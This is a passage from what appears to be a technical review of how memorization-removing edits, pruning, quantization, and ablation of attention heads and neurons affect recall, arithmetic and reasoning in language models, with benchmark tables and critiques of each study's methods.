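The damage can be limited to a single arithmetic step. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the unedited and edited models worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. Their working was identical word for word except for the total, which the unedited model correctly gave as 260 and the edited model gave as 220.

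The error resembles those seen after removing a single layer, where the plan was also correct but the calculation was wrong. Goodfire presents such examples as a sign that the drop in math performance comes largely from arithmetic errors. The scores on counting and multistep arithmetic make this plausible, but the researchers did not count how many errors were of each type, and they say that other solutions diverged more from the original. When Shrestha and colleagues had errors classified after heavy layer pruning, most of the additional errors were in logic.

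Answer length cannot explain this pattern, though it might explain the one seen after layer removal. Merullo and colleagues also found a large drop on plain two-digit additions and subtractions, which they tested with five solved examples in the prompt and no word problem. Performance on the Boolean puzzles, for which the model writes several lines of working, was unaffected.

### Facts about companies and countries

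The edit affected some of the 26 kinds of fact in Relations more than others. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, rose or fell by a few points at most, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent from its original level.

This fits the averaging argument. Many training passages mention Paris and France together, so a direction that helps retrieve the fact linking them affects the loss on many inputs and should have higher average curvature. Few passages name the head of a particular company, so the directions that help retrieve that fact would be among the first removed.

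But the researchers did not count how often the facts occur in OLMo-2's training text. They ordered the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represents each one in a simple linear form, a measure that roughly tracks frequency. Facts about chief executives also differ from facts about cities in ways other than frequency. For example, companies change their leaders, so training texts from different years contain different answers to the same question. Since OLMo-2's training text is public, someone could count how often each fact occurs and test whether rare facts are more fragile within a single relation.

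### Why arithmetic falls with facts

Logic survived the edit, but arithmetic fell slightly further than closed-book recall. The results therefore support a division between abilities that use directions important to many inputs and those that use directions important to few, rather than between reasoning and recall.

This also reduces the conflict with the layer-removal experiments of Nepal and colleagues, in which mathematics scores fell much further than trivia scores. The curvature edit likewise hurt mathematics more, cutting the GSM8K score by 34 percent and the TriviaQA score by 17 percent. The difference between the studies comes mainly from the logic puzzles, which Nepal and colleagues did not test. The two studies do not form a double dissociation between recall and reasoning, because arithmetic was more fragile than trivia recall in both.

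Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized individual sums, such as 30 + 60 = 90, as facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that most text never uses. Along the flattest half of the directions in the edited layers, memorized passages produced responses about 1.6 times as strong as those produced by OpenBookQA science questions whose prompts supplied the relevant fact. Two-digit sums and TriviaQA questions produced responses more like those of the memorized passages. Either explanation would account for the result for sums, so the measurements do not distinguish between them.

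*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which Merullo co-wrote, later found evidence for a calculator in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for this as for ordinary addition, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18's feed-forward block.

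These neurons split a sum into smaller ones that run in parallel. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 6 + 8. One group of neurons works with remainders after division by 2 (0 + 0 = 0), another with remainders after division by 5 (1 + 3 = 4), and a third with remainders after division by 10, where 6 + 8 leaves 4. The model also represents numbers by their remainder after division by 100, which locates the answer roughly but doesn't clearly separate neighboring numbers. Together, the remainders identify 14.

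A mechanism like this calculates answers, even for sums that were not in the training data, but only a small share of ordinary text would need it. The weight directions it uses could therefore have low average curvature, and an edit aimed at memorized passages might delete them. This explanation also fits the finding of Nepal and colleagues that mathematics in the same Llama model depends heavily on layer 18's feed-forward block.

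The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers had to strengthen these number representations to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, which leaves some doubt about how much the model relies on them in normal use. It is also unknown whether OLMo-2 has a similar mechanism in layers 23 to 25. One test would be to check which sums the edited OLMo-2 gets wrong. If it had memorized them separately, sums that are rare in the training text should fail first, as rare facts seem to. If it had instead calculated them with a shared mechanism, the errors should depend much less on how often a sum occurs.

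### Adding to flat directions instead of deleting them

If arithmetic depends on flat directions, we might expect writing new information into them to harm it. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *CrispEdit*. They used K-FAC to find the directions that matter least for predicting Wikipedia text, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 new facts, letting its weights change only along those directions.

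The model's GSM8K score rose from 73.5 percent to 76.0 percent after the training, and its MMLU score stayed at 69.5 percent. Training on the same facts without the restriction lowered the GSM8K score to 50.0 percent. Flat directions can evidently store thousands of new facts without noticeable harm to school arithmetic.

The two results are compatible, because curvature only predicts the effect of small changes. Adding a fact may shift the weights slightly along a flat direction and leave what was already there mostly intact. Merullo and colleagues set the coefficients to zero, which can be a large change, and a direction that is flat near the trained weights may become steep further away. The experiments also used different models, and Ikram and colleagues changed the down projections, which Merullo and colleagues left alone.

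### Other networks and other layers

Merullo and colleagues compared facts, arithmetic and logic in only one model, OLMo-2 7B. They also edited the 1-billion-parameter version, which reduced its recitation of training passages from 98.5 to 2.8 percent, but they report only recitation and perplexity for it. They found the same link between flat directions and memorization in an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10 percent of its pictures. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label to 3.5 percent of these mislabeled pictures, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label to 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent.

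The closest independent check is the study by Bernstein and colleagues, who used small networks and calculated each layer's curvature exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on the photographs but below 30 percent on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so the procedure did not separate them.

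This matters for the OLMo-2 results because Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trial. They tested early, middle and late layers, alone and in groups of up to three, and picked the choice that best suppressed recitation of known memorized passages. The selection therefore needed labeled examples, although the edit itself does not. Logical reasoning may have survived partly because it depends little on the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25. Applying the edit to other layers and running the same benchmarks would show whether logical reasoning is robust to losing flat directions or just relies on other parts of the network.

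The result can also depend on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training photographs wrong labels. In one late layer, the sharpest directions favored correctly labeled photographs when curvature was measured on those alone, but much less so when the mislabeled ones were included. Across the whole network, including the mislabeled photographs removed the separation between the two groups. Passages memorized word for word probably make up far less than 10 percent of OLMo-2's training text, so the problem may be milder there. The choice of text could still matter a lot for arithmetic, because measuring curvature on text full of worked sums should raise the curvature of the directions used for addition, and the edit might then keep them.

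Bernstein and colleagues also analyze a simple linear model that shows how an edit like this can delete useful information. Its inputs contain informative features, which predict the right answer, and random features, which help only to memorize wrong labels. If the random features have a variance of 1, an informative feature stands out from them only when its variance exceeds

1 + √(d / (n − r))

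where d is the number of random features, r the number of informative ones and n the number of training samples. With 100 random features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A feature with a variance of 1.2 is genuinely useful, but its direction blends into the noise, and removing the flat directions removes part of it too. Rare facts and arithmetic in a language model could be casualties of the same kind.

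The memorized passages may still be in OLMo-2 after the edit. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model's average exact match with the original text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased anything, and expect that further training could bring memorized text back. They did not test whether the lost facts and sums would return in the same way.

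## Shrinking models by pruning and quantization

Merullo and colleagues deleted parts of a model to stop it from reciting text. More often, people delete weights throughout the network to make a model cheaper to run. Studies of compressed models cover a wider range of sizes, including models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the results of two of the largest studies conflict on whether knowledge or reasoning suffers more.

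Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Most of the studies use one of two methods, SparseGPT or Wanda. Both run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to find weights that can be removed with little effect on each layer's output. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it acts on. A weight of 0.2 on an input of strength 5 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones.

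Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. A model typically uses 16 bits for each weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value.

### Early evidence that facts go first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune open models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5 percent of its original level.

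| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting text | 50% |
| Natural Questions, with a supporting text | 60% |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the known answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

The contradictory texts are a useful check because a model that answers from memory will get questions about them wrong. Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern when compared with larger ones, so the pattern is not specific to pruning.

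This agrees with the results of the curvature edit, which also harmed TriviaQA answers much less when the prompt included the relevant page. Together, the results show that recall is more fragile than the use of information in the prompt. None of these tasks requires several dependent steps, so the results don't show how recall compares with arithmetic or logic.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a small quantization experiment in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They trained some GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same integers. As they reduced the precision of the weights, recall of the random sequences fell far faster than recall of the formula-generated ones. A rule such as "add 3 each time" describes a whole sequence, but a model must store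 every number in a random one.

The researchers describe this as a contrast between memorization and reasoning. However, they measured accuracy on the training sequences, and continuing a regular pattern is much simpler than solving a word problem.

### Pruned reasoning models

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models that write long chains of thought. DeepSeek had distilled them from its much larger model R1, meaning it trained them on solutions R1 had written. The tests were 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, 203 logic questions from FOLIO, 250 questions about timelines from Temporal Sequences, and 100 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, which the models had to answer from memory.

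They pruned the 70-billion-parameter Llama with SparseGPT and ran each version once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sparsity | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 12.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
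| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

At 40 percent sparsity, the model kept 46 percent of its MuSiQue score but at least about 90 percent of its score on every other test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for stored knowledge than for reasoning, and they advise against pruning a model that has to answer from memory.

The order changes at the next step, 50 percent sparsity, where retention was 42 percent on AIME and still 46 percent on MuSiQue. Logic and timeline questions held up much better than either. The claim about knowledge and reasoning therefore depends on the sparsity and the kind of reasoning chosen. The MuSiQue drop is also only seven questions out of 100, although a score that gives partial credit fell too, from 21.8 to 13.8.

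The pruning results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen are inconclusive, because it answered only 1 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly before pruning. Zhang and colleagues count this score as further evidence, since Qwen has fewer parameters than Llama but performs about as well on reasoning. But the two model families also differ in training data, which could explain why Qwen recalls fewer facts.

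Their quantization results, which are averages of three runs on the same Llama model, are harder to explain by the number of weights. GPTQ and GPTAQ are two quantization methods.

| Version | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 66.7 | 10.3 |
| 4-bit, GPTAQ | 64.4 | 12.0 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 46.7 | 4.7 |
| 3-bit, GPTAQ | 54.4 | 5.7 |
| 50% of weights pruned, SparseGPT | 23.3 | 6.7 |

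The 3-bit versions kept every parameter but still lost more than half of their MuSiQue score, about as much as the pruned version. They did far better than the pruned version on AIME. Only the AIME difference is large enough to take seriously, because the damaged models' MuSiQue scores differ by only one or two questions. The results are therefore weak evidence of a double dissociation, although in proportion to the starting scores, 3-bit quantization harmed MuSiQue more and pruning harmed AIME more.

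MuSiQue is also a poor measure of knowledge alone, since each question requires the model to link facts as well as recall them. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten retrieved passages with each question. Its lenient score rose from 3.6 to 13.5, above the 11.0 the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored from memory. They take this as strong evidence that the smaller model lacks knowledge but can still reason across several facts.

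The comparison lacks a control because the larger model never received the passages and might have used them better. The smaller model was also built on a separate model specialized in mathematics, so it is not a shrunken copy of the larger one. Even with the passages, the smaller model gave the exact answer to only 2 percent of the questions. A more direct test would be to ask the pruned Llama about each fact separately, then ask it the combined question with the facts supplied.

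### A benchmark with the opposite result

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven ways of shrinking models and found that knowledge survived better than reasoning. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B retained 83.66 percent of its knowledge score and 40.15 percent of its reasoning score. Minitron-Depth, the retrained 16-layer version of the same model from the layer-removal experiments, retained 92.25 percent on knowledge and 46.96 percent on reasoning.

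Each figure is the average retention across several tests. The first five tests below make up the knowledge score, and the last three make up the reasoning score.

| Test | Original | Wanda | Minitron-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.4 | 40.6 | 60.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.7 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.5 | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 79.1 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
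| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 80.7 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76.8 | 19.5 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 30.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 23.3 | 27.8 |

None of the knowledge tests requires recalling a fact without answer choices, and HellaSwag and PIQA mainly test common sense. After pruning with Wanda, retention on MMLU, which depends most on specialized knowledge, was 66 percent, or 43 percent after correcting for guessing. The other four tests raised the average to 84 percent.

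The reasoning average is misleading too. The pruned model retained about 25 percent of its score on both GSM8K and MATH-500. It retained 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a four-option test on which the original model scored only 8 points above guessing. The pruned model still lost a larger share of its score on mathematics than on MMLU, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

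The Minitron-Depth result is harder to dismiss, because the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but only 39 percent of its GSM8K score. However, the model had already received extensive retraining, so these scores do not show the effect of pruning alone. Further training later restored most of its arithmetic performance.

In one supporting test, von Rad and colleagues removed 9.62 percent of Llama's weights, taking them only from the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, or one half of the layers. Reasoning retention fell to between 10 and 21 percent, compared with 40 percent after Wanda removed half the weights across the whole network. Zhang and colleagues used a different method to remove 30 percent of the weights from an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama and saw almost no loss on AIME. Until someone explains the mismatch, von Rad's test adds little support.

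### Where the disagreement comes from

Differences in answer format explain part of the disagreement. Von Rad and colleagues tested knowledge by checking which of the listed options the model rated most likely, but for GSM8K and MATH-500 the model had to write out a solution and reach the right result. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge with MuSiQue, where the model had to link facts and then produce the answer itself. Knowledge was therefore relatively easy to show in the first study and unusually hard to show in the second.

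The studies also drew their conclusions at different sparsities. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on results at 40 percent sparsity, where the MuSiQue score had fallen by more than half and the AIME score by only about a tenth. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights, and at that level the 70-billion-parameter Llama also kept slightly less of its AIME score than of its MuSiQue score.

Model size also matters. When Von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half the weights from two of the distilled Llama models, the 8-billion-parameter version retained 69 percent of its GSM8K score and the 70-billion-parameter version retained 95 percent. Larger models generally lost less, but SparseGPT reduced the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3's score from 71.7 percent to 0.8 percent.

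Task difficulty can matter even more than model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that kept 95 percent of its GSM8K score kept only 36 percent of its AIME score, averaged over three runs, at the same sparsity and with the same pruning method. Similarly, Qwen-2.5-7B pruned with Wanda kept 93 percent of its MMLU score and 87 percent of its GSM8K score, but only 56 percent on the harder problems of MATH-500. Comparing only MMLU and GSM8K in this model would show little difference between the effects of pruning on knowledge and on arithmetic.

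Finally, the damage depends on the calibration data. SparseGPT and Wanda normally use ordinary web text, which contains few worked solutions. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT with mathematics and science questions instead, Llama-3.1-8B pruned to 50 percent sparsity scored 55.0 percent on GSM8K, up from 36.9 at the same sparsity, and 56.9 percent on MMLU, up from 48.3.

SparseGPT works differently from the curvature edit, but this result makes it more plausible that the edit would also have preserved more arithmetic ability with different text.

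### Models that fail to stop

Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may come from repetitive output rather than weaker reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found models at 70 or 80 percent sparsity repeating a sentence until they ran out of space. This probably explains why the pruned Llama scored 11.8 percent on FOLIO, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 percent.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, studied this failure in distilled reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They pruned the models with SparseGPT and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. The table covers only the harder MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model solved.

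| Model and sparsity | Correct | Finished but wrong | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 7B, 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 14B, 50% | 89.2% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 14B, 60% | 74.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |

When sparsity rose from 50 to 60 percent, nearly all the additional failures were answers that never finished. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 answers at 60 percent sparsity, 41.4 percent already contained the correct result, typically after about 2,100 tokens. The model then kept generating text, often repeating itself, until it reached the limit.

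At 50 percent sparsity, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's token limit to 65,536 reduced its share of unfinished AIME 2025 answers from 42.5 to 12.5 percent but hardly changed its accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also fed the pruned models correct solutions written by the unpruned ones and measured the probability they gave to the token that ends the reasoning at the point where it belonged. On AIME 2025, this probability was 0.957 for the 7-billion-parameter model at 60 percent sparsity and 0.036 at 70 percent. Moderate pruning therefore left the model able to detect a finished solution, but it often failed to reach that point when writing its own.

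Failure to stop does not explain all the unfinished answers. More than half did not contain the correct result, and those that did may also have contained wrong ones. If the 41.4 percent share also applied to the problems in the table, about 7 of the 22 points that the 7-billion-parameter model lost at 60 percent sparsity would come from problems where it had reached the correct answer but continued generating text.

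Attempts to fix the looping suggest that it accounts for a smaller share of the lost accuracy. The researchers compared the residual stream between continuations that finished and ones that looped, then added the average difference to the stream while the model was writing. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen at 60 percent sparsity, this raised average accuracy on mathematics and code from 44.0 to 47.1 percent, recovering about a ninth of the loss from the unpruned model's 71.9 percent. On code alone, the adjustment raised the score from 37.6 to 42.9 percent, while retraining the remaining weights raised it to 51.8 percent. The researchers conclude that heavy pruning also destroys some real ability.

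The same fault appears in other work on different tasks. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning raised the average length of a model's reasoning on GSM8K from 386 to 799 tokens, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On AIME, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose by 13.1 points and accuracy fell by 14.0 points.

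Pruning and quantization may differ in how often they cause loops. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) examines a model that uses only a few of its many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Removing experts raised the share of problems that ended in a loop by 36.7 percentage points and lowered the share solved by 30.0 points. Quantizing the unpruned model to 2 bits instead of 4 added no loops, although earlier researchers had seen 2-bit quantization cause them in models of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

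Such a difference could help explain why the Llama model Zhang and colleagues tested scored so much higher on AIME after 3-bit quantization than after pruning. Counting the unfinished answers from both versions would test this.

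## Disabling selected attention heads and neurons

Wanda and SparseGPT remove the weights that seem to matter least to a model. Other methods find and disable the attention heads and neurons that matter most for one task. If disabling one set impaired closed-book recall but largely spared reasoning, and disabling another did the reverse, this double dissociation would suggest that recall and reasoning use partly separate components. The strength of that evidence would depend heavily on how researchers chose the heads and neurons.

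### Choosing the parts

The simplest method classifies each neuron by the difference in how often it fires on recall and reasoning questions. A neuron that fires on 90 percent of recall questions and 20 percent of reasoning questions counts as a recall neuron. However, a neuron can fire during a task without contributing to the answer. For example, one that detects digits will fire on word problems even if the model doesn't use it to calculate.

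Activation patching directly tests whether an activation contributes to a model's answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give models with 7 to 14 billion parameters pairs of logic puzzles. In one prompt, A is true, B is false and C means "not A or not B", so C is true. The other prompt changes only B, to true, so C is false. They save the activation at one layer and one token from the first run, insert it into the second, and measure how far the answer moves back towards "true". A large shift means that the activation carries information the model uses.

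A third method computes each weight's Wanda score as the model processes examples of a task, then disables the highest-scoring weights instead of the usual lowest-scoring ones. It is much faster than patching, but it measures how heavily the model uses a weight, not how the weight affects the answer.

Any ablation method needs a random control, because disabling enough of a network harms almost any task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroed chosen sets of attention heads, then zeroed the same number of heads drawn at random from outside those sets, repeating the random draw five times. This control is imperfect because the chosen heads may have larger outputs than the random ones, in which case zeroing them would disturb the network more.

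### A double dissociation on 60 questions

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation between recall and reasoning, which the layer-removal and curvature experiments did not show. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that behave differently on recall and reasoning questions, then disabled each group.

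| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

General fragility can't explain this pattern, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind. A drop of 15 percent is four or five questions, and 2 percent is less than one. Suppose that disabling the recall parts caused five new errors on recall and one on reasoning. If six errors fell at random among the 60 questions, at least five would be on recall about one time in ten. The other half of the result, roughly four errors against one, would occur by chance about one time in six.

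The two findings together are unlikely to be due to chance if the researchers tested the parts on different questions from the ones they used to choose them, but they do not mention a separate set.

The reasoning questions also vary in how much inference they require. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks what continent Paris is in. A model could remember the answer or copy "Europe" from the prompt. Other reasoning questions are much harder, such as working out the grammar of Chickasaw, a Native American language, from a few translated sentences. These require inference, but they are also full of unfamiliar words, so the parts of the model that respond to them may be processing foreign text rather than reasoning.

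Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and late layers mainly support reasoning, but their list of consistently specialized layers fits this conclusion poorly. In a model with 28 layers, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 recall layers run from 3 to 25.

It is also unclear how much of the model Fartale and colleagues disabled. Fifteen layers are more than half of it, and Shrestha and colleagues severely impaired a Qwen model of the same size on simple sums by removing only seven. A loss of 2 percent on reasoning is only plausible if Fartale and colleagues disabled far less than everything on their list. Their summary of results mentions three model families, but they describe experiments only on Qwen and leave Llama and Mistral to future work. The dissociation is worth trying to replicate, but it is weak evidence as it stands.

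### Heads that copy from the prompt

An older experiment used a more specific criterion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. They counted a head as copying a token if, while the model wrote that token, the head attended most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. Each head's score is

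retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine out of ten tokens scores 0.9.

Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. Masking the top 50 lowered every tested model's score for finding the hidden sentence to below 50 percent, while masking 50 random heads did much less harm. With its retrieval heads masked, a model might recommend the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich mentioned in the hidden sentence.

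Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct made little difference to its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue when the model answered directly. When it wrote a chain of thought, masking them lowered its scores substantially, and its reasoning often missed important details of the question.

The model has to look back at the prompt much more often when it writes a chain of thought than when it answers directly, so this result isn't clear evidence of damage to reasoning that spares recall. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the model must copy the 48 from the question and later the 24 from its own working. If it can't, it will get the total wrong however well it adds. Direct answers to GSM8K are also a poor comparison, because a model of this size probably gets few right to begin with.

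Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) were mainly looking for a way to reduce false answers, but their tests in *DeCoRe* also distinguish between the two explanations. They masked retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked MuSiQue questions with and without supporting text, and with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for random heads are averages over several draws.

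| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 56.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue, closed-book, direct answer | 7.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| MuSiQue, closed-book, chain of thought | 14.6 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| MuSiQue, open-book, direct answer | 58.8 | 46.7 | 55.7 |
| MuSiQue, open-book, chain of thought | 69.8 | 47.4 | 64.9 |

Masking retrieval heads did far more harm than masking random heads when the prompt included the supporting text, even if the model answered directly. Without that text, the harm was no greater than from masking random heads, even if the model linked facts in a chain of thought. Retrieval heads therefore matter for using information in the prompt, including when the model reasons from it.

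The closed-book MuSiQue scores are low, which leaves little room for a drop. Even so, when Gema and colleagues masked 100 selected heads, the closed-book chain-of-thought score halved to 7.3 percent. Masking 100 random heads lowered it almost as much, to 7.4 percent.

Retrieval heads may also explain why switching off attention in the middle third of the hybrid model Falcon reduced performance on GSM8K so much more than on MMLU. The model may still have been able to calculate but not to look up the numbers.

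### Weights that matter for mathematics

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find weights that a model needs for mathematics and little else. They scored every weight twice with Wanda's formula, once on GSM8K problems and once on questions from either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension test. In each layer, they set to zero the weights that scored in the top few percent for mathematics but not for the other test.

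Researchers pruned selected mathematics weights in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The pruned models lost nearly all their ability to solve GSM8K problems, while their MMLU and RACE scores fell about as much as when the researchers pruned the same number of random weights. In the smallest Llama model, the pruned weights made up 1.5 to 1.8 percent of the total. The second scoring step used to select the weights is essential, since pruning all the top mathematics weights without it destroyed the models' other abilities too.

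Scores on MMLU and RACE held up partly because the method protects the weights that matter most for those tests. Christ and colleagues therefore also tested the models on tasks they had not used to select weights. The models mostly kept their performance on common-sense questions but not on three other sets of mathematics problems. One of these sets is multiple choice, so the models had lost more than the ability to write out a solution. The experiment separates mathematics from reading and exam questions but not from recall, because none of the tests measured closed-book recall without answer options.

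Christ and colleagues found that the mathematics weights were spread roughly evenly through the smallest Llama model, and concluded that mathematical reasoning is not concentrated in a few layers. This seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues' finding that mathematics depends heavily on one or two layers. However, Christ and colleagues' method takes the same share of top-scoring weights from every layer, which makes a fairly even spread likely. The number of weights selected in a layer is also a poor indicator of how much damage removing them would do.

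In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in English, German, French and Hindi on three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Applying it to the top 0.5 percent of weights in the largest model lowered its English GSM8K score by 94.8 percent from its original level, but its RACE score by only 4.0 percent. Results in the other languages were similar, and the selected weights overlapped between languages more than expected by chance, especially in the middle layers.

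The damage is less selective at other settings. Disabling the top 5 percent of weights in the smallest model cut its English MMLU score by 27.5 percent, from 45.8 to about 33. Guessing scores 25, so the model lost roughly 60 percent of its score above that level. Christ and colleagues tried eight settings for each model and reported the one that worked best, so their results don't show how selective the damage usually is.

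Removing only about 16,000 weights from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its GSM8K score by 19 percent, to about 88 percent. The gain was under 5 percent with a more lenient marking scheme that accepts a number anywhere in the answer. Shomali and colleagues found from the answers that the pruned model mainly followed the requested format better and wrote shorter solutions, which it was more likely to finish. Format can't explain the collapse at higher pruning settings, because the lenient scores fell just as far there.

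Both groups also tried strengthening the mathematics weights by 1 or 10 percent instead of removing them. Christ and colleagues raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points, but Shomali and colleagues saw little benefit in their larger models. When an answer improved, the plan usually stayed the same and a calculation error disappeared. Layer removal and the curvature edit often caused calculation errors of this kind. Pruning can do broader damage. In an example from Christ and colleagues, the pruned model no longer wrote a coherent solution.

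### Steering between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed a model's activations without disabling any of its parts. They ran four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two groups of questions. The reasoning group included GSM8K, and the memory group included PopQA, a set of factual questions. They split a third set of exam questions between the groups according to how much reasoning GPT-4o judged each question to need. At a given layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question over each group and took the difference:

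r = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for memory questions)

While the model answered, they added αr to each residual stream vector in that layer. A positive α makes the vector more like those for reasoning questions, and a negative α more like those for memory questions.

In Llama-3-8B, a positive α raised the GSM8K score from 49.0 to 53.1 percent, and a negative α raised the PopQA score from 33.4 to 35.6 percent. The other three models gained less on these two tests, between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Lowering α also improved accuracy on the memory-based exam questions but reduced it on GSM8K problems with altered numbers.

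In one exam question, a sound wave travels at speed v, and the task is to find the speed of another wave with four times its frequency. Llama's reasoning produced the wrong answer, v/4. After the researchers steered the model towards recalling from memory, it correctly stated that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency.

This suggests that a model can fail because it treats a question as the wrong kind of question. The direction could switch between two ways of answering that use the same layers and neurons, so the result doesn't show that facts and reasoning occupy different parts of the network. The main results compare steering only with no steering. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on this direction.

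### Do different abilities use different parts?

The best evidence that models use separate parts for different kinds of tasks comes from Han and colleagues, who studied much larger models. Disabling the neurons most important for one language task lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on everything else by less than 0.5 percent. Disabling formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on formal reasoning tasks by 32.0 percent. Physical reasoning neurons were less selective. Disabling them lowered scores by 16.0 percent on similar tasks and by about 4 percent elsewhere.

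Models without their language neurons still reasoned well but made grammatical mistakes, while models without their physical reasoning neurons wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions. This is a convincing double dissociation between language and physical reasoning, but Han and colleagues did not include closed-book recall as a separate group.

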